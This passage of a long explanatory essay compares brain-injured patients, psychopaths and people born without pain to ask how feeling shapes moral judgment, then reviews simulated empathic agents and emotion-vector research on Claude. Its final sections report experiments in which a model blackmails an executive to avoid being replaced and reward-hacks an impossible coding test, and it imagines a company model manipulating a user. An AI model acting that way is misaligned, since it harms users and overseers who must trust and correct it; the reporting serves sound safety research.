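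Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the payoffs:

| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
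| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the game. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. The patients also seemed to lack a physical warning. Their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, changed after wins and losses. But according to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, they never developed the rise that healthy players show before drawing from a bad deck.

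In the best-known version, which Bechara and colleagues published in 1997, ten healthy players began to sweat before drawing from the risky decks, and to avoid them, before they could say what was wrong with them. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. If this is right, a person can know that an option is bad and still lack whatever turns that knowledge into a better choice.

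Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the 1997 study's questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. They repeated the game with healthy players and asked detailed questions about each deck, such as how much players expected to win or lose from it on average. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, and players' answers often showed this knowledge before their choices did. So the game gives little reason to think that players' bodies register which decks are better before the players consciously know it.

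The objection is less serious for a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* stresses that the hypothesis allows a role for cognition and holds only that emotion comes first and contributes to explicit knowledge. Maia and McClelland also studied only healthy players, so their result doesn't explain why the patients did badly.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered an explanation in 2005 that doesn't rely on gut feelings. The first eight cards in deck B each win $100 with no loss, so players learn to like the deck and then have to change their minds. Patients with this kind of damage struggle to reverse what they have learned. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, similar patients did as well as healthy people. Healthy players aren't a perfect standard either. Steingroever and colleagues concluded in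 a 2013 review that many of them prefer decks with rare losses, including deck B.

It is also unclear how much the somatic marker hypothesis depends on the body. Damasio allowed that the brain can often skip the bodily reaction and use a stored imitation of it, which he called the "as-if" loop. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because defenders can say that a patient who plays well without bodily reactions is using the loop. It also makes the hypothesis less discouraging for engineers, because a stored signal that marks an option as bad and changes the choice, without a bodily reaction, is close to what a learned proxy would be.

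### Moral dilemmas after frontal damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested the moral judgments of six patients who had suffered prefrontal damage as adults. Their skin barely reacted to disturbing pictures. A psychologist used interviews and relatives' reports to rate the patients, and found five of the six severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The comparison groups were 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

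Everyone read 50 scenarios, including the footbridge dilemma, and said whether they would take the action described. The three groups gave similar answers to the 18 scenarios that raised no moral question and the 11 in which the harm was impersonal, such as diverting the trolley. The patients differed on 13 of the 21 "personal" scenarios. In those 13, the harm would save lives or do some other good, and people in the comparison groups disagreed with one another. For example, a parent in hiding could smother a baby whose crying would give away the whole group. The patients said yes more often than either comparison group in all 13. In the other eight, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the work of looking after it, every patient and practically everyone in the comparison groups said no.

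The patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If 30% of healthy people would smother the baby, about 67% of the patients would. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the ordinary rules, including that harming people is wrong and that saving more lives is better, but lacked the horror that usually decides between the rules when they conflict. An adviser like this would probably agree with Ana's friends that she shouldn't abandon her father for a better flat, but he might disagree with them if the extra salary would pay for a stranger's operation.

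The study had only six patients, and their difference from healthy people only just reached statistical significance. Later work mostly supports the finding. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine other studies in which patients with frontal injuries or frontal dementia tended to make the same kind of judgment. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* mentions exceptions, in which patients' verdicts were normal but the reasons they gave were less mature.

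Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for forming memories and picturing scenes in detail, produces the opposite result. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage were less willing than healthy people to sacrifice one person to save several, and their skin reacted more strongly. Perhaps they felt the horror of the act but couldn't picture the deaths it would prevent vividly enough to weigh against it.

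In the ultimatum game, patients with frontal damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. An economist who fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to these rejections would conclude that the patients have an unusually strong dislike of getting less than others. They seem to feel too little on other people's behalf and too much on their own, so it would be a mistake to treat them as people who reason without feeling.

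### Whether psychopaths lack moral knowledge

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of guilt and empathy, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Clinicians usually diagnose it when a person scores at least 30 out of 40 on a checklist. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared psychopaths to colour-blind people. He wrote that one patient could repeat the words for goodness, love and horror without realising that he didn't understand them. If Cleckley was right, a system that had only learned to use these words well would have the same problem.

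Most children can tell a moral rule from a convention by about age three or four. They think it would be fine to speak without raising a hand if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. In 1995, Robert Blair asked ten psychopathic offenders to judge both kinds of rule-breaking and concluded that psychopaths often fail to distinguish them.

Sackris points out in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that little evidence supports this conclusion. Only six of the ten men failed, and not in the way Blair had expected. They treated conventions as moral rules, as if wearing pyjamas to a restaurant were as bad as hitting the waiter. Men in a secure institution have an obvious reason to sound strict about rules. Sackris adds that attempts to repeat the result have failed "without exception", but that seems too strong, since other researchers cite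 later work by Blair as evidence for the same deficit.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni and colleagues told 109 offenders that half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and half broke only conventions, then asked them to sort the acts. The offenders couldn't do well just by sounding strict, because anyone who called every act immoral would get half of them wrong. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the men did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

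In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy gives two reasons for caution about this result. Telling the men how many acts belonged in each group made the task easier. And although the total score made no difference, men who scored high on its emotional part, which covers traits such as shallow feeling and lack of remorse, sorted the acts less well. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the men's answers. Levy suggests that clever offenders can learn how other people use moral words and sort the acts by that pattern. A language model has far more practice at this than any offender, so its success on such a test would be very weak evidence that it had anything like empathy.

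*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) reports a similar result for moral dilemmas. Fourteen psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men answered 21 dilemmas. The men also did a stressful task, to check that the psychopaths were emotionally flat. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. All three groups nevertheless answered the dilemmas in much the same way, and were less willing to harm someone with their own hands than at a distance.

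The title of that paper is stronger than its data support. With only 14 psychopaths, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopaths said yes more often than the comparison groups, and in four of these by 20 to 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues also classified men as psychopaths if they scored at least 26 on the checklist, a lower threshold than usual. And because the men answered "Would you …?", they reported what they would do, which may differ from what they think is right.

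People's moral choices can differ from their moral judgments. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, people with strong psychopathic traits were more likely to choose to sacrifice one person to save several, but no more likely to judge it acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites evidence that such people find moral conflicts less unpleasant. They may know the same moral rules as other people but mind breaking them less, which is roughly what Cima and colleagues proposed.

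Combining studies can reveal a real difference that a small study would miss. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas, which accounts for under 3% of the variation, and 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning, which accounts for 1%. Sackris also cites a 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues, which found diagnosed psychopaths about as capable of moral judgment as anyone else.

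Sackris thinks researchers were looking for a separate faculty of moral judgment that doesn't exist. In his view, people judge moral questions with the same general abilities they use for everything else, so nobody could lose moral judgment alone. This is a good argument against Cleckley's picture of total moral colour-blindness, but it doesn't rule out a narrower loss. Those general abilities may need information that empathy usually provides, and a person without empathy would then judge badly only where that information was essential.

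Some studies have found narrow losses of this kind. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared how 20 criminal psychopaths and 25 other offenders judged stories in which someone did harm, tried to, or did neither. The psychopaths differed mainly on accidents, which they judged more acceptable. Suppose a nurse gives Ana's father the wrong pills because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle. Most people excuse the nurse but remain slightly uneasy because he suffered. Someone who doesn't feel for him can judge only by the nurse's innocent intention. The psychopaths' verdict isn't obviously wrong.

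*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separated two kinds of harm that standard dilemmas combine. It found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about frightening people much more than judgments about injuring them. The rules against injury are well known and easy to state, but a person may have to appreciate how bad fear is to see what is wrong with frightening someone. The participants came from the general public, so the result may not apply to diagnosed psychopaths.

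People with psychopathic traits may also have a slightly inaccurate idea of what others think. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked one group whether they personally found an act acceptable and another group whether society would. The results suggested that people give unusual answers partly because they understand society's standards differently and partly because their own standards differ. Age also seems to matter. In research reported by SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, juvenile offenders showed a wider range of moral abnormalities than adults do, perhaps because adults have matured or have learned what to say.

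### Judging a pain one has never felt

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They burn themselves on stoves, and some walk on broken bones. Unlike psychopaths, they have no particular reason to lie about what they feel, and they have a normal range of other emotions, so studying them comes closer to a fair test of whether someone can judge a feeling they have never had.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested about a dozen patients born unable to feel pain. The patients rated the pain in written descriptions of painful events about as high as other people did, and were about as good at recognising pain from facial expressions. When they watched video clips that showed an injury but no face or cry, their pain ratings were lower on average than other people's and varied more from one patient to another, and the clips upset them less. Patients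 who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher ratings, while empathy made little difference to other people's ratings.

The patients had learned from other people which events hurt and how hurt people look, and this was usually enough to judge someone's pain. It failed when they had to judge the pain from the injury alone, with nobody reacting to it. Language models seem to have a similar weakness when a writer leaves feelings unstated.

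In 2009 Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned the brains of a similar group while they watched others in pain. *Walking a fine line* describes how the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which normally respond both to one's own pain and to other people's, were active in the patients too. But only the patients showed a link between higher empathy scores and stronger responses in areas near the midline of the brain that people use to take another's perspective. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suggested that the patients were using emotional perspective-taking to make up for sensations they couldn't simulate.

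In the Science News article *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who wasn't involved in the study, said the same regions might explain how a man can understand menstrual pain or anyone can sympathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that people born without a limb are distressed by images of injury to the body part they lack, and seem to understand the pain by inference.

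The patients' distress complicates the comparison with machines. Someone who has never felt pain but has felt fear, disgust and sorrow can use those feelings to appreciate why pain is bad. The 2006 results fit this idea, because patients with more emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher. The experiments therefore support the claim that people can judge an unfamiliar feeling by drawing on familiar ones. They leave open whether anyone could do this without any feelings, and whether pain teaches its sufferers something that no description could.

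### When experience sharpens judgment and when it hardens it

The evidence only partly supports Ana if she prefers an adviser who has also lost a parent. Her preference could be reasonable, because if a missing feeling leaves gaps in someone's judgment, a person who has had the feeling should judge better.

Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald ran five studies in 2011 on social pain, such as the hurt of being left out. Their basic method was to have some participants play a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. These participants then judged social pain to be more severe than others did. In the last study, middle-school teachers who were feeling excluded thought that emotional bullying hurt more, and recommended more help for its victims and heavier punishment for the bullies, than other teachers did.

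Everyone in these studies had presumably felt left out at some point, but participants who weren't feeling excluded at the time gave lower estimates even of the pain they had suffered themselves in the past. Nordgren and colleagues conclude that people underrate social pain unless they are feeling it. The studies can't quite establish this, because nobody knows the correct rating, and a person who has just been snubbed might exaggerate. Still, the difference between the groups means that at least one of them was wrong, and an adviser's estimate of Ana's loneliness abroad could depend on whether the adviser had recently felt excluded.

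Coming through a hardship can make people less sympathetic to others who fail to cope with it. Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren reported five studies of this in 2015. In one, people read about a man who planned to jump into Lake Michigan in March but lost his nerve at the last minute. Those who had made the jump themselves a week earlier were more contemptuous of him than those who were about to make it. In another, more than 200 people read about a man who couldn't find work and started selling drugs. People who had been unemployed but had since found work judged him more harshly than people who were still unemployed or had never been.

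The harshness applied only to people who failed to cope. People who had been bullied were less sympathetic than others towards a bullied teenager who lashed out, but more sympathetic towards one who coped. Ruttan and colleagues found that those who had endured a hardship tended to see it as easier to overcome, because they remembered that it was bad but also knew they had managed. When the researchers asked 112 people who would be kindest to the boy who lashed out, 99 wrongly chose someone who had been bullied.

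Some of this effect might reflect the kind of person who recovers quickly from unemployment or bullying. But in one of the five studies the researchers created the distress themselves, and the effect still appeared. An adviser who nursed a dying father and coped may therefore understand Ana's grief well but still be the wrong person to tell her that she could have gone. If she had gone and broken down abroad, that adviser might have judged her most harshly.

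Being in pain doesn't reliably make people more sympathetic either. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, people with complete spinal injuries scored lower than healthy people on concern for others and on taking their perspective, and those in chronic pain were less inclined to respond helpfully to someone else's pain. Constant pain may leave a person with less attention for other people's pain, but the injuries had also changed how the participants' brains process bodily sensation, so pain may not be the whole explanation.

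### Imagining compared with asking

People who haven't had an experience usually try to imagine it. *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, a 2009 paper by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, compared this with relying on the report of someone who has had it. Before a five-minute speed date, some women saw the man's photograph and profile and predicted how much they would enjoy meeting him. Others made the prediction knowing only how much a previous woman had enjoyed meeting him, and they were more accurate. The result was the same when 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Most participants nevertheless believed that knowing about the event would be more useful than knowing how a stranger had felt.

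This result is encouraging for a system that has thousands of reports but no imagination, though it depends on how alike people are. Suppose women rate a date with a certain man between 60 and 80 out of 100. One woman's rating then predicts another's to within 20 points. Now suppose half of the daughters who refuse a post abroad rate their satisfaction with the decision at 80 and the other half at 20. A randomly chosen report from one of them will be exactly right for Ana half the time and 60 points off otherwise. Its average error is 30 points, the same as always guessing 50 without any report. The speed-dating study included only 25 women, all students at one university, so they may have been more alike than most strangers.

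Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley (2018) tested imagination more directly in 25 experiments. They told some participants to put themselves in another person's place before asking them to judge emotions from faces, detect lies or predict a spouse's opinions. This didn't consistently improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it overall, although most people expected it to help. In the final experiment, participants who talked to their partner about the questions before predicting their partner's answers were more accurate.

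*Adolescents' Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents* explains that taking someone's perspective helps people stop assuming that others think as they do, but what they assume instead isn't reliably more accurate. People can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* describes participants in Eyal's experiments who tried harder and felt sure that they had adopted the other person's point of view. In its own study of visitors' attitudes to American Indians, an invitation to imagine another life made people more emotional but no less prejudiced.

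How a person imagines someone else's feelings may make some difference to how accurately they judge them. *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* distinguishes imagining oneself in the other person's situation from imagining how that person sees it. It cites studies by Lobchuk and colleagues in which family carers rated cancer patients' symptoms more as the patients did when they imagined the patient's view than when they imagined themselves in the patient's place. It also warns that those studies measured accuracy poorly. Ana's brother might try to imagine how their father sees his situation to judge what he can bear, though he could also ask him.

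Eyal and colleagues' experiments compared people who had been told to imagine another person's perspective with people who hadn't. Both groups had a lifetime of feelings to draw on and probably used them without being told, so the experiments don't show whether feelings help people understand each other. They do suggest that an adviser learns more by asking another question than by spending longer imagining how someone feels. A machine can ask as many questions as Ana is willing to answer, though people like her brother may still say they're fine when they aren't.

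### How far these cases apply to machines

The frontal patients who gave normal answers to the easier dilemmas had learned their morals before their injuries, while their feelings were intact. People with early injuries do worse. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. They behaved badly and, unlike patients injured as adults, also reasoned about moral problems at a childish level. In 2014 Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that patients injured in childhood were more willing than others to endorse harming people for selfish reasons. The groups were very small, but the findings suggest that a child may need certain feelings to learn moral rules in the ordinary way.

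A child learns moral rules from a few thousand scoldings and apologies, and feelings may be why so few are enough. A language model learns from an enormous number of written judgments by people who had the feelings. So we can't infer from the early injuries that a model will fail to learn the rules, or from the late injuries that it will apply them as well as the patients did.

All of these people have other feelings. The psychopaths in a 1997 experiment by Blair and colleagues reacted weakly to pictures of crying faces but normally to pictures of a snake or a shark, so they at least knew what it is like to feel threatened. People born without pain still feel fear and sorrow. If a machine has no feelings at all, nobody in these studies resembles it, and its judgment might have larger gaps than theirs, or different ones.

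The comparison with psychopaths can also make machines look worse than they are. A psychopath wants money, sex and status, and lacks the guilt that might help restrain him. Most of the harm he does comes from that combination. A machine without guilt need not want anything for itself, so it may have no motive to exploit Ana. But its designers can give it goals that do the same damage. A care company could train a model to keep the company's rooms full, and the model might then persuade Ana to leave her father in one of them.

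## What turns knowledge of another's feeling into a reason to act?

The care company's model might predict exactly how lonely Ana's father would be in one of its rooms and still try to move him there. His loneliness counts against the move only if the model's design or training makes it count. Some researchers think a machine must itself be vulnerable to harm before other people's suffering will matter to it. Others have trained machines on bodily signs of fear. Language models may have learned something comparable from text without anyone designing it.

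### Machines that can come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors, so that the robots would have something to protect. They reasoned that a machine has nothing at stake in what it does unless it has something to regulate, as a living body does. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps conditions in the body, such as temperature and blood sugar, within survivable limits. Man and Damasio see feelings as the way a creature with a mind registers how well this regulation is going.

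Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, extended the argument to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They criticised engineers for teaching machines to recognise feelings, or to behave as if they shared them, without making the machines affected by those feelings. Such a machine resembles a sociopath, who can read people's feelings well without being troubled by them. The researchers proposed a machine that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic, so that harm to others affects it too.

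This proposal would give a machine needs of its own and link them to other people's needs. These are separate parts, because a machine could have its own needs without that link. Man later helped test what each part contributes.

### Agents that share food

Capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh sometimes share food when only one has any. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated this with two simple agents, an owner and a partner. Only the owner has food, which it can eat or pass to the partner. At every step, a fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry agent stays hungry until it gets food. The run ends when either agent has been hungry for ten steps in a row.

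The owner learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its reward depends on its drive, a number that rises as the agent moves away from the state it needs to be in:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

Here β is a fixed scale. Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of owner. One kind responded only to its own hunger. Another could also see whether the partner was hungry, which they call cognitive empathy. A third couldn't see the partner's state, but the partner's drive formed part of its own:

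D = D(owner) + w × D(partner)

Here, homeostatic coupling, or affective empathy, means setting the weight w at 0.5. The fourth kind of owner had both the sight and the coupling.

Without coupling, owners let their partner starve whether or not they could see its hunger. Coupled owners kept both agents alive. Those that couldn't see the partner's state passed food very often, apparently to be on the safe side, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry. So owners helped because of the coupling, and seeing the partner's state made their help less wasteful.

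Real agents can't look directly at each other's hunger, so Yoshida and Man also made the owner infer it. Each agent displayed an expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed formula generated from its energy level. The owner learned to work back from its own expressions to its own energy level, and then applied the same method to its partner's expressions. One of these tests took place in a corridor with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other. The average number of steps that the pair survived was:

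| Type of owner | Trained to read expressions | Not trained to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Coupled to the partner | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observes and coupled | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

The ranges cover owners given the information either as the raw expression or as an inferred energy level. Agents in the corridor lose 0.003 units of energy per step, and the run ends if an agent's energy falls one unit below the ideal level. A partner that starts at the ideal level and never eats lasts 333 steps, so partners of owners that only observed them lived about as long as they would have alone.

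The right-hand column surprised Yoshida and Man because coupled owners that read expressions with an untrained, random formula still kept their partners alive much longer than observant owners did. The results for these coupled owners varied widely between runs, and nobody has yet explained them. They suggest that in this simple world an owner with a motive to help can do more good than one without, even if it has much worse information about its partner.

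### One step of the game

A calculation shows why seeing the partner's hunger changed nothing. Yoshida and Man defined drive as the negative logarithm of a state's desirability, which is 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry. Drive is therefore 0.05 when fed and 3.00 when hungry.

Suppose the owner is fed and the partner is hungry. If the owner eats, it stays fed for certain and the partner stays hungry. If it passes the food, the partner is fed, but the owner runs a 10% risk of hunger. The owner's expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35.

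| Choice | Owner's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 + 3.00w |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 + 0.05w |

Passing gives the lower total when w is above about 0.1. It carries a one-in-ten chance that the owner goes hungry but is certain to end the partner's hunger, so the partner's hunger has to matter at least a tenth as much as the owner's for passing to be better. Passing is clearly better at the weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man used, but at a weight of zero the owner eats, no matter how well it can see the partner's hunger.

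With the same weight of 0.5, the owner keeps the food if both agents are hungry. Passing it would certainly leave the owner hungry, so passing is worthwhile only when w is above 1. This calculation covers a single step, whereas the simulated agents learned over long runs, but it shows how w affects the choice. The weight works like θ in Battigalli and Dufwenberg's guilt formula. A player with a θ of zero can know exactly how much the other player expected and still keep all the money.

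### What vulnerability contributed

These results support only part of the case for vulnerable machines. Every owner in the simulation had needs of its own, but the owners motivated only by those needs let their partners starve. Yoshida and Man (2024) concluded in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, that helping requires some motive beyond an agent's own homeostasis.

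The study didn't test an owner with a stake in its partner's hunger and no needs of its own. By the formula, such an owner would pass food at every step, because nothing would count in favour of eating. It would then starve, unless it were a machine that didn't need food. So in this game, the owner's vulnerability competes with its reason to help.

Vulnerability did help the owners learn to read their partners, since each used its own expressions to work out what its partner's meant. This depended on both agents having the same expression formula. A robot would learn much less about a dying man from its own falling battery, and could learn more about him from what people have said and written.

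The design may also have made observation look less useful than it is. Owners earned reward only when their drive fell, so an owner that kept itself fed lost nothing when its partner starved and the run ended. If owners had earned reward for each step that both survived, a selfish owner might have learned to share once it could see that its partner was hungry.

A third simulation partly answers this objection. Both agents moved around an open field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Each therefore had a selfish reason to keep the other alive, but agents without the coupling still didn't learn to help. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so the benefit may have come too rarely for a selfish agent to learn from it.

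The coupling gives an agent a motive in a limited sense, because its choices now depend on its partner's hunger. In the program, the coupling multiplies one number by another and adds the result to a third, though Yoshida and Man describe it as feeling what others feel. The results do not show that the agent feels anything when its partner goes hungry. Whether such a motive could be enough for moral agency is a separate question.

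### A reward learned from drivers' pulses

A machine's motive can also come from human bodily responses. In *Visceral Machines* (2019), Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor made an early attempt to turn human fear into a reward. They measured the pulses of people driving in a simulator. Under stress, blood vessels in the fingers narrow and the pulse there weakens, often before anything has gone wrong. A neural network learned to predict this response from what the driver could see.

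McDuff and Kapoor then trained a simulated car by trial and error. Its reward combined success at the driving task with the network's prediction of how a human body would respond to the view ahead. With an ordinary reward, the car might get no signal until it hit a wall. With the predicted pulse added, the car lost reward as it approached the wall, and it learned faster and crashed less often during training.

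The car had no pulse and nothing to fear, so it used a learned proxy. Engineers made the proxy influence the car's actions by adding it to the reward, just as Yoshida and Man did with the partner's drive. The proxy also has the limits of the human pulse data behind it. A pulse changes with excitement as well as fear, and it doesn't respond to a danger the person hasn't noticed. An adviser trained this way on the bodily responses of grieving people might learn to avoid whatever upset them, including conversations they needed to have.

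### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called activations, which its successive layers then transform. The researchers wanted to know whether particular emotions, such as guilt or fear, corresponded to particular patterns in these numbers, although nobody had programmed such patterns into the model.

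The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one. The stories covered 100 topics, such as an employee who has to train their replacement. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so a guilty character had to show guilt through actions, thoughts and speech. The researchers recorded the model's activations as it read each story back, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get that emotion's vector. Suppose activations contained only two numbers, which averaged (5, 3) for guilt and (2, 3) for all emotions. The guilt vector would be (3, 0), and an unusually high first number would indicate that the model was representing guilt. They also removed patterns common in unemotional dialogues, because these probably reflected topic or style.

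The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "guilty" vector became active when a user wrote that they had forgotten their mother's birthday and been at a party instead. In another test, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was much more active when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The user sounded equally cheerful in both cases, so the difference reflected the danger of the dose rather than the user's mood.

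To find out whether the vectors affected choices, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in every possible pair. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low.

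They then steered the model by adding emotion vectors to its activations while it ran. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for the words describing an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would mean that the model picks an option 77% of the time instead of 50%. Across 35 emotions, the more strongly an emotion had correlated with the model's preference for an activity, the more adding its vector raised the activity's score (r = 0.85).

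This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's stated preferences, but it is less clear how. Adding the bliss vector to the words "format data into tables" might change how the model evaluates the activity, or it might change which activity the model interprets the words as describing.

### Desperation and misconduct

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model in situations where it could do harm. In one, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It can blackmail him by threatening to expose the affair. They used an earlier version of the model because the finished version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

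In another test, the model had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate method allowed. The lists used to check the program happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, which a formula can add up quickly. The model could cheat by looking at a few numbers and applying the formula to the whole list, but the program would then give wrong totals for other lists without any warning. Researchers call this reward hacking because it passes the test while defeating the test's purpose.

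| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" or towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Over seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

Other emotions had less obvious effects. A little added anger increased blackmail, but a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the effect of desperation.

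Steering the model away from "nervous" made blackmail more common. Its output then included confident justifications for the threat and few moral doubts. Something like nervousness normally seems to hold the model back, much as dread held Ana back. But it doesn't always do so, since the unsteered model still blackmailed the executive in about a fifth of the runs.

### Whose emotion the vectors represent

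Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and say that they do not imply any subjective experience. One reason is that the vectors are not specific to the assistant. The model uses one set for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, and it reuses both sets for users, assistants and characters in stories. The researchers found no equivalent in the model of the difference between a person's own grief and their idea of a friend's.

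The vectors also track the emotion relevant to the next few words. A vector can fade as soon as the text moves on, whereas someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers trained a separate detector for lasting moods. It did well on held-out examples similar to its training data, but in ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotion. They acknowledge that the model may store moods in a form their methods missed, or retrieve them from the earlier text when needed. The model also has no heartbeat or hormones, which some theorists consider essential to emotion.

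The model's use of the same vectors for different characters matters for Ana too. Steering towards "desperate" made the model act as a desperate character would, which is different from responding to somebody else's desperation. The study offers only indirect evidence about such responses. When users described losing a job or ignoring chest pains, activation of the "loving" vector rose sharply as the model began its reply. Training seems to have connected a user's trouble with a caring answer, as w connected the partner's hunger with the owner's choices. A more direct test would suppress the model's representation of the user's distress and check whether the model still tried to help.

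### What replications and critics say

Other researchers have found similar vectors in models that anyone can download. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted them from two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In Claude, the main difference between the vectors correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlations in the two small models were 0.76 and 0.83, although one model represented pleasantness most clearly in its early layers and the other in its later ones. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, also found the link between emotions and preferences in Llama 3.1 8B.

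These similarities are weaker evidence than they seem. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that even a simple program that maps words by their meaning would probably group emotions in much the same way. The important question is whether the vectors change behaviour, which van der Ben and colleagues didn't test. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of every model tested, the smallest of which had only 124 million parameters.

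The blackmail result has been harder to reproduce. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on the larger Gemma 4 31B, found blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with added desperation, 91% with calm removed and 82% with calm added. With 100 runs per condition, a gap at least as large as the one between 82% and 91% would appear about 6% of the time if steering did nothing, so the results don't firmly support the page's claim of a causal effect. The rate without steering was also so high that added desperation had little room to increase it.

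*Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that tracks how badly a task is going. Adding this direction raised cheating on one impossible programming task from 41% to 87%. On another, where the model cheated 97% of the time without steering, subtracting it steadily reduced cheating. The effect came through the model's persistence, which *Breaking Bad* distinguishes from mere desperation, so "desperation" may not be the best name for what drives the cheating. A chess player can likewise know that a game is going badly, and change plans, without being upset.

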